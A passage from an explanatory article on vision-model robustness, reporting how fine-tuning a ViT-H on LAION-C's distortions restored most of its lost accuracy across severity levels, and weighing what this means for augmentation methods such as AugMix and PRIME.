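Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H on about 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with LAION-C's own distortions applied. Accuracy over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, restoring about 71% of the lost accuracy, while clean accuracy on the 16 categories fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

The next table averages their results over mosaic, vertical lines, glitched and luminance. It leaves out shapes and stickers because the published breakdown by level for those two does not match the published averages.

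| ViT-H accuracy (%) | Level 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.1 | 81.7 | 61.3 | 49.2 | 34.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 97.6 | 96.2 | 94.3 | 88.7 | 80.9 |
| Share restored | 75% | 80% | 86% | 78% | 71% |

Training on transformed pictures recovered most of the accuracy lost on these four distortions, even at level 5. Accuracy at that level rose from 19.4% to 90.0% on vertical lines but reached only 47.7% on mosaic. The model evidently learned things from this training that it had not learned from two billion web pictures.

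But this was training on the test distortions, which the rules of ImageNet-C discourage. Li and colleagues ran the experiment to show that the pictures still contain enough information to classify them, and they advise against training on LAION-C for any other purpose.

AugMix and PRIME have a harder task because they are meant to prepare a network for corruptions they do not reproduce. The fine-tuning result does not show how much either would add to a web-trained model. On ImageNet-C there may be little left to gain, since the large models' accuracy drops only slightly as severity rises. LAION-C leaves more room for improvement, but PRIME's weakness on partly hidden pictures may limit its gains there. A direct test would fine-tune the same web-trained model on ImageNet for the same length of time with and without PRIME, then compare the two versions on both benchmarks at each severity.
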